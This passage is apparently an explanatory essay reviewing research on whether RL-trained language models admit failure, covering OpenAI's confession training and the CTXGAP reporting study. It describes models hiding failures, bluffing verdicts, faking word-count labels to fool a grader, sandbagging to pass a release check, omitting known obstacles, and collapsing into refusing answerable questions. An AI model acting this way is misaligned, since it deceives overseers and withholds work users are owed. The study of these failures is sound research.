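| OLMo-2-1B, Countdown | 20 | 0.072–0.903 | 0.375–0.492 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, shortest path | 20 | 0.000–0.986 | 0.460–0.610 |
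| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 19 | 0.000–0.770 | 0.150–0.561 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Countdown | 8 | 0.056–0.628 | 0.302–0.619 |

The 32B model had no special training in admitting failure and admitted it because the prompt asked it to. Solve rates also varied more in the two larger models, so the small ones give the clearest evidence that admissions can vary while ability hardly does. A few runs with Gemma and Phi models didn't show the same large spread in admissions. The researchers counted admissions in the main runs by searching for phrases such as "unable to find". Broader searches reduced the spread but left a good deal of it.

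Very small chance differences can change how a training run turns out. In one test, the researchers kept the seed and the puzzles fixed and changed only how the computer split each batch of calculations, which affects nothing but rounding. Across six ways of splitting the batch, the disclosure rate ranged from 0.186 to 0.848. The problem is not limited to admissions. When the researchers taught the model to say "Thanks for the question" in a random half of its answers, the phrase appeared in anywhere from none to 90 per cent of answers after later training. But when a marker in the prompt indicated whether to use the phrase, the model still followed the rule perfectly at the end of 19 of 20 runs.

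### Blame for the whole answer

One reason to expect admissions to decline was that training often gives a whole attempt a single reward, as *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* points out, so every sentence shares the credit or blame. An admission appears in a failed answer, which scores below average if other answers in the group succeed. Training then makes the admission less likely, along with the answer's arithmetic errors. A false claim of success is penalized in the same way, but it sounds much like a true one, so rewarding correct answers probably helps keep such claims likely.

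Feng and colleagues found that this credit worked against admissions in all 517 groups where it could arise. That consistency follows from how the reward works and does not show how much difference the credit made. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from blame raised the disclosure rate by 0.19 on average. In three larger experiments, with 15, 20 and 20 pairs, the changes were +0.052, +0.045 and −0.006, all small enough to be due to chance. Removing the blame for failure entirely did not reduce the differences between runs either, and it lowered the solve rate by about 6 percentage points. Adverse credit can therefore affect admissions, but it does not explain why one model admitted 90 per cent of its failures and another 26 per cent.

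The researchers also tried rewarding the reports directly. On the arithmetic task, a reward could bring admissions back as long as the model still made some. In programming tasks where the model had stopped reporting failure, the reward alone produced no failure reports that matched the actual test results.

### A penalty for drifting

A developer can instead try to preserve admissions. Feng and colleagues added a penalty that grew as the model's word probabilities moved away from those of the starting model. They applied it only to failed answers in the correct format, so the model could change freely when it succeeded.

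In 20 pairs of runs on Countdown, the penalty reduced the standard deviation of the disclosure rate from 0.189 to 0.089 and lowered the solve rate by about 6 percentage points. Some of the reduction in spread came from slower learning, because models trained without the penalty had a standard deviation of 0.139 when they were solving about as many puzzles as the models trained with it. On the shortest-path task, the spread fell by about 70 per cent and the solve rate by 8 points.

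The results for the 7B model were better. The standard deviation fell from 0.281 to 0.090, the average disclosure rate rose from 0.32 to 0.80, and the solve rate rose by 7 points. This was one model on one task, so it doesn't show that the penalty has no downside for larger models. The penalty also preserves the starting model's behavior, so if that model hid most of its failures, the penalty would tend to keep it hiding them.

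The researchers tried penalizing changes only near the admission, to avoid holding back the model's progress on the puzzles, but they detected no benefit. Penalizing changes to the failed reasoning worked about as well as penalizing changes to the whole failed answer. It also held back progress about as much, probably because the model has to change that same reasoning to get better at the puzzles.

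The penalty seems to work best when it is used from the start. In models that had trained with it for 150 steps, later variation was less than half as large if the penalty stayed on for another 150 steps than if it was switched off. When the researchers introduced it only after training without it, the variation fell less, and the reduction was not statistically significant. Che and colleagues offer a possible reason. They prove, for simplified models, that the pull of the usual drift penalty and the push from the reward both contain the factor *p* × (1 − *p*). Both therefore weaken when a behaviour is nearly gone, which is when the penalty would be most needed.

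### When honest verdicts survive training

An honest report sometimes takes work because the agent has to support it with evidence. Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model that answered "buggy" had to give a counterexample, an input that made the function fail, which a program could check. Tests can't prove that a function has no bugs, so answering "correct" earned a fixed reward *b* on every function, even when the answer was a bluff. On a buggy function, the honest answer earned *r*, but only if the counterexample worked.

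Let *v* be the share of the model's counterexamples that work, measured before training. The honest verdict earns more on average than the bluff when

*v* × *r* ÷ *b* > 1.

If *v* is 0.7 and the reward for bluffing is 0.3, for instance, the reward for a valid counterexample must exceed 0.43. Bottman and Oblomkov predicted that honest verdicts would survive training above this threshold and die out below it. They tested this in seven conditions, four of which used logic problems where the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. They counted a run as surviving if the model still gave the honest verdict in at least 60 per cent of the cases that called for it, and as collapsed if it did so in 20 per cent or fewer.

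| Task and model | *v* before training | Highest ratio at which every run collapsed | Lowest ratio at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, proofs two levels deep | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after practice | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Logic, proofs three levels deep | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after practice | 0.77 | None | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
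| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.71 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse. Most of the limits in the table rest on a single run, and the gap between 0.95 and 2.00 on code is wide. Still, the prediction used only the two payoffs and a number measured before training, with nothing adjusted to fit the results. These runs all concern the honest verdict described above, except in mathematics, where the certain payoff went to "I don't know" and survival meant that the model kept answering.

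Some runs survived slightly below the threshold because the model got better at finding evidence. To test this explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the rate the starting model would have earned the reward. The lottery gave the model no reason to improve. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold on the logic problems, five runs with the checker survived, while all nine with the lottery collapsed. At a ratio of 0.95, the four runs with the checker first became much less honest and then recovered to between 68 and 85 per cent, as *v* rose from 0.77 to about 0.87. The race in the paper's title is the model's need to improve before honest verdicts become too rare for it to practise on.

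Runs just above the threshold could also look like failures early on. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy functions that the Qwen coder called buggy fell from 66 per cent to zero by step 30, then recovered to 39 per cent by step 100. The drop occurred because training quickly taught the model to say "correct" about functions that were correct, and at first this carried over to the buggy ones. When the researchers trained the model on buggy functions alone, the drop disappeared, but after 30 steps the model no longer called any correct function correct.

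### Paying too much for honesty

Above the threshold, a higher reward for honesty is not always safer, because the same carry-over also sets an upper limit. Measurements on the two code models before training put that limit at a ratio of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, Bottman and Oblomkov found that both models recognised correct functions about as often after training as before. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct functions that the coder called correct fell from 80 to 45 per cent, and Phi's share fell from 74 to 52 per cent.

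Those two models called 93 and 87 per cent of the buggy functions buggy. A developer who measured only how often a model reports real trouble would have preferred them to the better-balanced models.

The mathematics runs show a similar danger for "I don't know". A correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. According to the threshold, the model should have kept answering as long as the penalty was below 2.34. At four times that penalty, both runs ended with the model answering "I don't know" to at least 99 per cent of new problems, including every problem the starting model had solved in all eight tries.

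Che and colleagues studied this kind of collapse. If answering everything loses points on average, a model can drift toward refusing everything, even questions it would probably get right. Its average reward then rises toward zero, which looks like progress to the developer. Within ten training steps, models in their tests stopped answering questions they could still solve.

### Early training and first reactions

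Marek changed his estimate by 15 percentage points after seeing the director thank Ines once. For an agent in training, each score slightly changes its tendencies, but it starts the next task with no memory of the last one or of how it was graded. It therefore can't reason, as Marek can, that a new director may be kinder than the old one, or rule out what it has already tried. The model that failed to find red-red-green kept sampling much the same guesses, whereas a person with a pencil could have worked through all the combinations.

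Each reaction has little effect by itself, so the nearest equivalent of a "first reaction" is the early part of training. In the simple formula, though, the order of rewards makes no difference on average. A hundred updates under the faulty grader take the agent from admitting half of its failures to admitting about 4 per cent, and a hundred under the corrected grader take it back to half. The agent also ends at half if the corrected grader comes first. Order mattered for Marek because he stopped speaking up altogether, while the agent still admits a few failures that the corrected grader can reward. Order starts to matter for the agent if it stops admitting failures entirely, or if it changes in some other way in the meantime.

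Bottman and Oblomkov trained three runs on the harder logic problems at a ratio of 0.92 from the start. The share of honest verdicts fell to between 4 and 15 per cent, then ended between 20 and 47 per cent. They then applied the same payoffs to the same model after a period of training that rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence. In three runs, the share of honest verdicts never fell below 67 per cent. Starting generously and becoming stricter later worked much better than being strict throughout.

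The model had become better at producing evidence, so the honest verdict now scored higher than the bluff under the stricter payoffs. It had not come to trust its grader, so this is weaker support for a kind first reaction than it appears. On the easier problems, the researchers also tried a generous period with the lottery, which gave high rewards but did not improve the model's skill. After the payoffs became stricter, honest verdicts dropped to 29 per cent before recovering, whereas after a generous period with the checker they never fell below 89 per cent. Each of these results came from a single run. For people, the closer comparison may be a director who helps Ines learn to test her software, rather than one who applauds her.

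Like people, models may stay silent about problems they still recognise. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the starting model's internal activity to tell which conclusions followed from the facts. In ten models that had collapsed into bluffing on the easier problems, the same classifier still separated true conclusions from false ones well, although the models no longer reported the difference. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes something similar in agents trained with collective rewards. In two of three oversight tests, the agents reported problems to humans less and less as training went on, though they generally still recognised that the situations were wrong. The reward may not have accounted for reports to outsiders, but the experiments did not isolate the cause.

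A high disclosure rate early in training doesn't guarantee a high rate later, either. Feng and colleagues saved a model halfway through training, at step 150, and continued from that state ten times with different random sampling. By step 300, the disclosure rates ranged from 0.112 to 0.880. This was the widest spread in eight such tests, and most were much narrower. But across the 20 original runs, a model's rank at step 150 was a poor predictor of its rank at step 300.

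Disclosure rates varied widely after longer training. Three of the 1.5B models continued to step 600 and had rates of 3.9, 0 and 0 per cent. Five 7B models ranged from 0 to 91.8 per cent at the same step. In another model that continued to step 1,200, the search for set phrases found admissions in only 6.7 per cent of failures, while broader searches found them in about 90 per cent. That model had mostly changed its wording, so a developer who relied on the narrow search would have wrongly concluded that it had stopped admitting failure.

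## Does rewarding honesty separately make agents admit failure?

In the arithmetic puzzles that Feng and colleagues used, an admission was part of a failed answer and was penalized along with it. OpenAI has tried putting the admission in a separate report with its own score. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the method, which OpenAI tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models at the time.

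The model first completes a task. It is then asked for a report, called a *confession*, on how well its answer followed its instructions. During training, one grader scores the answer for everything from correctness to style, and another scores the confession for honesty alone. Nothing the model admits in the confession changes the answer's score. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a post on OpenAI's research blog, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare this to an anonymous tip line. The model can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep any reward its bad work earned.

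### A letter from a chef

A confession has three parts. The model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, including unstated ones. It then judges whether the answer satisfied each one, and finally lists anything it was unsure about, such as an ambiguous request or a difficult judgement call. The grader checks whether the list of instructions is complete, the judgements are accurate and all the doubts are included.

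In OpenAI's main example, a user asked for a letter in which a famous chef tries a new sport, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model noted in its reasoning that it might not hit the counts exactly, but then labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)" as if it had. Such labels can improve the score only if the grader doesn't count the words. In OpenAI's English translation, the third sentence is labeled "(12)" but has 20 words.

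The model's confession lists the instruction to describe the sport as followed and cites the lines about tennis. It lists the word counts as not followed, since the first sentence did not appear to have 12 words. (In the translation it has 11.) The confession admits this failure clearly but is less candid about the labels. In OpenAI's paraphrase, it mentions them as part of the attempt to get the counts right, although they made the letter look correct when it was not.

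### Why the truth might score better

Barak and colleagues argue that a model that has learned to fool the task grader usually won't fool a separate honesty grader as well, because honesty is the easier way to earn the second reward. They imagine a hard programming task on which the model has a 10 per cent chance of passing the tests honestly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the task grader, so training favours cheating. If the model then denies cheating, it might also have a 50 per cent chance of being believed. But it can easily show how it cheated, so an honest confession may well convince the honesty grader more than half the time.

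| What the model writes | Chance of reward if honest | Chance of reward if it cheats or lies |
|---|---|---|
| The program | 10% | 50% |
| The confession | 90% | 50% |

The 90 per cent is invented, and any figure above 50 would do. In general, let *c* be the chance that the grader accepts an honest confession and *f* the chance that it accepts a false one. Honesty earns more when

*c* > *f*.

The second grader can therefore be quite inaccurate, as long as it is more likely to accept a true confession than a false one. Barak and colleagues expect this because checking one fault that the model has pointed out is easier than searching a whole answer for faults. Yang and colleagues' results with coding agents are consistent with this, since their AI judge did about 13 points better when it checked an agent's claims one by one. While writing the confession, the model can also draw on internal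 states from the original task that it never put into words and that an outside judge can't see, although Barak and colleagues don't yet know how much this helps.

The separate scores also keep a generous reward for admitting failure from encouraging failure. Training applies the confession's reward only to the confession, so it gives the model no direct incentive to fail. But the same model writes both texts, so some habits could still carry over from one to the other.

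### What the training changed

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks designed to bring out bad behaviour, such as breaking instructions, exploiting a flawed test or making things up. These tasks differed from the ones used in training. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases.

The 95.6 per cent includes cases in which the model behaved well, so it is not the share of failures the model confessed to. If the model misbehaved in one case out of five, the 4.4 per cent of cases in which it hid a failure would be 22 per cent of its failures. If it misbehaved in four out of five, they would be 5.5 per cent.

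To test the argument more directly, the researchers deliberately used an AI grader that was bad at counting words to score both the answers and the confessions on tasks like the chef's letter. As training went on, the model learned tricks such as the labels. The weak grader gave its answers higher and higher scores, but a stronger grader found that they were getting worse. Although the model could fool the weak grader about the letter, it still scored best by confessing truthfully afterwards. Its confessions became more accurate during training, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure to follow the instructions.

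Confessions about word counts are relatively easy to check, though. If a confession points to a sentence with 11 words instead of 12, even a poor counter has only one sentence to check. A confession that a billing program will fail for one customer in a thousand would be much harder to check.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after an improved version of the training, using another AI model to sort them by how they described the bad behaviour each test was designed to detect. When the behaviour had occurred, training made the model more likely to list it as the cause of a failed objective, and less likely to say only that it was unsure whether it had happened. The untrained model had therefore already raised the problem as a doubt in some of its confessions. Asking for a confession probably produces some of the honesty by itself, which gives training some admissions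 to reward.

When the model had not behaved badly, training changed little, because the model already tended to say it had behaved well or not discuss the matter. It showed no sign of confessing to everything, as Bottman and Oblomkov's code models began to do when the reward for honesty was too high.

The trained model seemed to do worse on one test, which looks for sandbagging, or doing badly on purpose. In this test, the model learns that its developers will not release it if it scores above 50 per cent, so it has a reason to give wrong answers. After training, it admitted to the wrong answers in some of its confessions without saying that it had given them to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline. That seems generous, because the developer most needs to know whether a wrong answer was an ordinary mistake or an attempt to get past a safety check.

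OpenAI ran these experiments itself, with relatively little data and computing power, and presents the results as a proof of concept. The method should be easy to extend, because grading doesn't require knowing in advance whether the model broke a rule. Barak and colleagues want to use it throughout the training of OpenAI's models instead of only on special tests of honesty.

### Keeping the reward for bad work

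Confession training does not discourage the cheating itself. In the programming example, a model that cheats and then confesses earns an average of 0.5 for the program and 0.9 for the confession, or 1.4 in total. A model that makes an honest attempt and reports it truthfully earns 0.1 for the program and 0.9 for the report, or 1.0 in total. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule for self-reporting, a model that confessed would still face nearly all of the expected penalty for cheating, but here it keeps the whole gain.

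OpenAI concedes that confessions "do not prevent bad behavior; they surface it", and recommends them mainly for monitoring and diagnosis. A developer who learns from a confession that a model passed a test by exploiting a flaw can fix the test so that the next model gains nothing from the same trick. Similarly, a director might thank Ines for admitting she skipped the check on the customer records, and then make the check compulsory for everyone.

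Suppose the developer went further and cancelled the reward for any answer that the model confesses to having faked. Cheating that the model didn't admit would still be rewarded, so over time training would favour cheating that never appears in a confession, and the developer would lose the warning. Repairing tests has a milder version of the same problem, because the developer learns only about the flaws that confessions reveal.

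### Mistakes the model misses or can't easily explain

When models in OpenAI's tests failed to confess, it was apparently mostly because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. That is reassuring about deliberate deceit, but a customer waiting for a £40 refund is no better off if the agent misread the error message than if it hid it. Barak and colleagues expect the most blatant and intentional misbehaviour to be the easiest to confess convincingly, so confessions should be least reliable for honest mistakes.

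The list of doubts in the third part of a confession can help with some of these. An agent may not know whether the refund went through, but it can say that the tool's reply was unclear. Somebody still has to check the work, because an agent can't report a mistake it never suspected. Ines, likewise, could not mark her project red until the trial transfer showed that accounts were going missing.

Subtle cheating is a problem for the argument itself. Suppose an agent has altered some test data in a way that takes a page to explain. If it confesses only to a few trivial faults, the grader notices the omission 1 time in 100. If it explains what it did, the grader misunderstands 1 time in 20 and marks the confession as inaccurate. Then *c* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.99, so the agent scores higher on average by hiding the change.

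A developer could respond by giving the grader more time to investigate or by penalizing omissions heavily. If an accepted confession scores 1 and a misunderstood one scores 0, a penalty of more than 4 for each omission the grader discovers would make honesty the better choice again. But no penalty is large enough if the grader never discovers that kind of omission. Confession training is therefore better suited to a model that writes false word counts than to one whose tricks no grader can find.

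### Asked and unasked admissions

Models also confess in response to a question, but people who use agents mostly read ordinary reports. A model that confesses a failure when a developer asks may still leave it out of a report to a customer.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared what coding agents report with what they say when asked. The study, called CTXGAP, followed agents through 37 tasks based on known software problems. The agents investigated each problem, wrote a fix, tested it and then assessed the remaining risks. At each stage, an AI system picked out facts from the record of the work, such as a failed attempt or an unresolved risk, and turned them into questions. The researchers put these questions to a copy of the agent and to an AI reader that relied on either the agent's reports or some fuller record.

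| Who answered | What they could draw on | Score on 4,799 questions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own working context | 93.6% |
| An AI reader | The full record of the work | 92.7% |
| An AI reader | Everything shown in the terminal window | 73.6% |
| An AI reader | The agent's reports | 52.0% |

Much of what the agents could have told a supervisor never reached their reports in a usable form, even when the work succeeded. On the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the final fix, someone reading only the reports would have scored 34.8 percentage points lower at the end than someone with the full record.

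One agent was working on Django, a framework for building websites. It found that, on some sites, a user who changed their password and then visited from another device could get a server error instead of a normal logout. Its progress reports did not convey this. The agent may have been willing to explain the risk if asked, but a supervisor who had never heard of it had no reason to ask.

More of the gap came from facts that the reports mentioned in too little detail than from facts they left out. Two people who examined a sample of the facts the reader had missed estimated the shares at 55 to 59 per cent and 34 to 42 per cent respectively. When the researchers added a bare mention of a fact to a report, the reader did no better, but adding evidence from the record raised the score by about 19 points compared with the bare mention. Similarly, if Ines wrote "some issues with the data transfer"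 beside a yellow mark, the director would still not know that one account in fifty had disappeared.

The 40.7-point gap between reports and the full record overstates what a supervisor loses, because no sensible report includes everything. Reports averaged about 6,600 characters, against 25,500 for the terminal text. But on 125 questions that two AI models both judged relevant to supervision, the gap was still 36 points. When an AI model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at the same length, the score rose by only about 8 points. Choosing the contents better would help, but some of the loss comes from keeping reports short. The readers were AI models, and a human supervisor might miss more than they did or be better at sensing that something was wrong.

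Xu and colleagues asked about specific facts, including progress as well as failures, so their figure of 93.6 per cent does not measure how often agents disclose failures. In a confession, an agent answers a vaguer question, roughly whether it fell short in any way, and may answer it less fully. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might confess honestly to what developers ask about, "but not to questions we did not know to ask for".

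For that reason they recommend also reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In a first comparison, an AI monitor often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes improved its results. Some of those tests were a poor fit for confessions because they measured whether a hint or a bias had influenced the model rather than whether it had done anything wrong. But confessions still work when a model answers without writing out its reasoning.

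In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, Sol. The company reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, in two tests, both models failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention unprompted that an obstacle, such as a missing file, had blocked their work. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) says the models performed about as well as their predecessor on most alignment tests and lists this result as an exception. He calls the obstacles "known", and if the agents did know about them, they concealed them.

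This shows that an AI developer can make a model more capable while its ordinary reports become less complete, but not that confession training fails, because the reward in that training applies to a report that somebody has requested.

OpenAI found that adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. An instruction to mention obstacles is in effect a question asked in advance, so this fits the pattern in CTXGAP. Adding an instruction is also much cheaper than training a new model. But whoever writes it has to anticipate what an agent might leave out, and an agent that runs without the instruction may leave it out again. A company could also have its software request a confession after every task and attach it to the report, so customers would have to read the confession but wouldn't have to know what to ask.

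### Applause without help

When Fields showed the Edge in red, Mulally applauded the admission without pretending that the car was fine. OpenAI's confession training also judges the admission separately from the work, using two graders, and keeps the two judgments apart more strictly than a person can. Ines's director may sincerely promise not to hold a red mark against her, and then remember it in December when choosing whom to promote. Confession training also doesn't require the model to believe a promise, because it rewards honest confessions whether or not the model expects a reward.

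The second grader also checks whether the confession is true, so a model that confesses to a fault it doesn't have should lose points. Applause alone, by contrast, can tempt managers to overstate their projects' problems.

Mulally also got Fields help, but confession training has no such step. The model confesses after it has finished its answer, which is too late for the admission to get it help with the word counts, so the value of help in Ines's calculation, *H*, is zero. That hardly matters for a letter about tennis, but an agent halfway through a refund could benefit from a working payment tool or a human colleague.

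A developer could ask for the admission earlier and respond by supplying the missing file or repairing the tool. Reporting an obstacle would then improve the agent's chance of completing the task, so training on the task alone would give it a reason to speak up unasked. But the two scores would no longer be separate, because an admission that brings help can also raise the reward for the task. An agent might learn to report trouble it could have dealt with itself, like a manager who knows that every red mark brings an extra engineer. The developer would have to check the agent's tool calls to see whether it had really tried.
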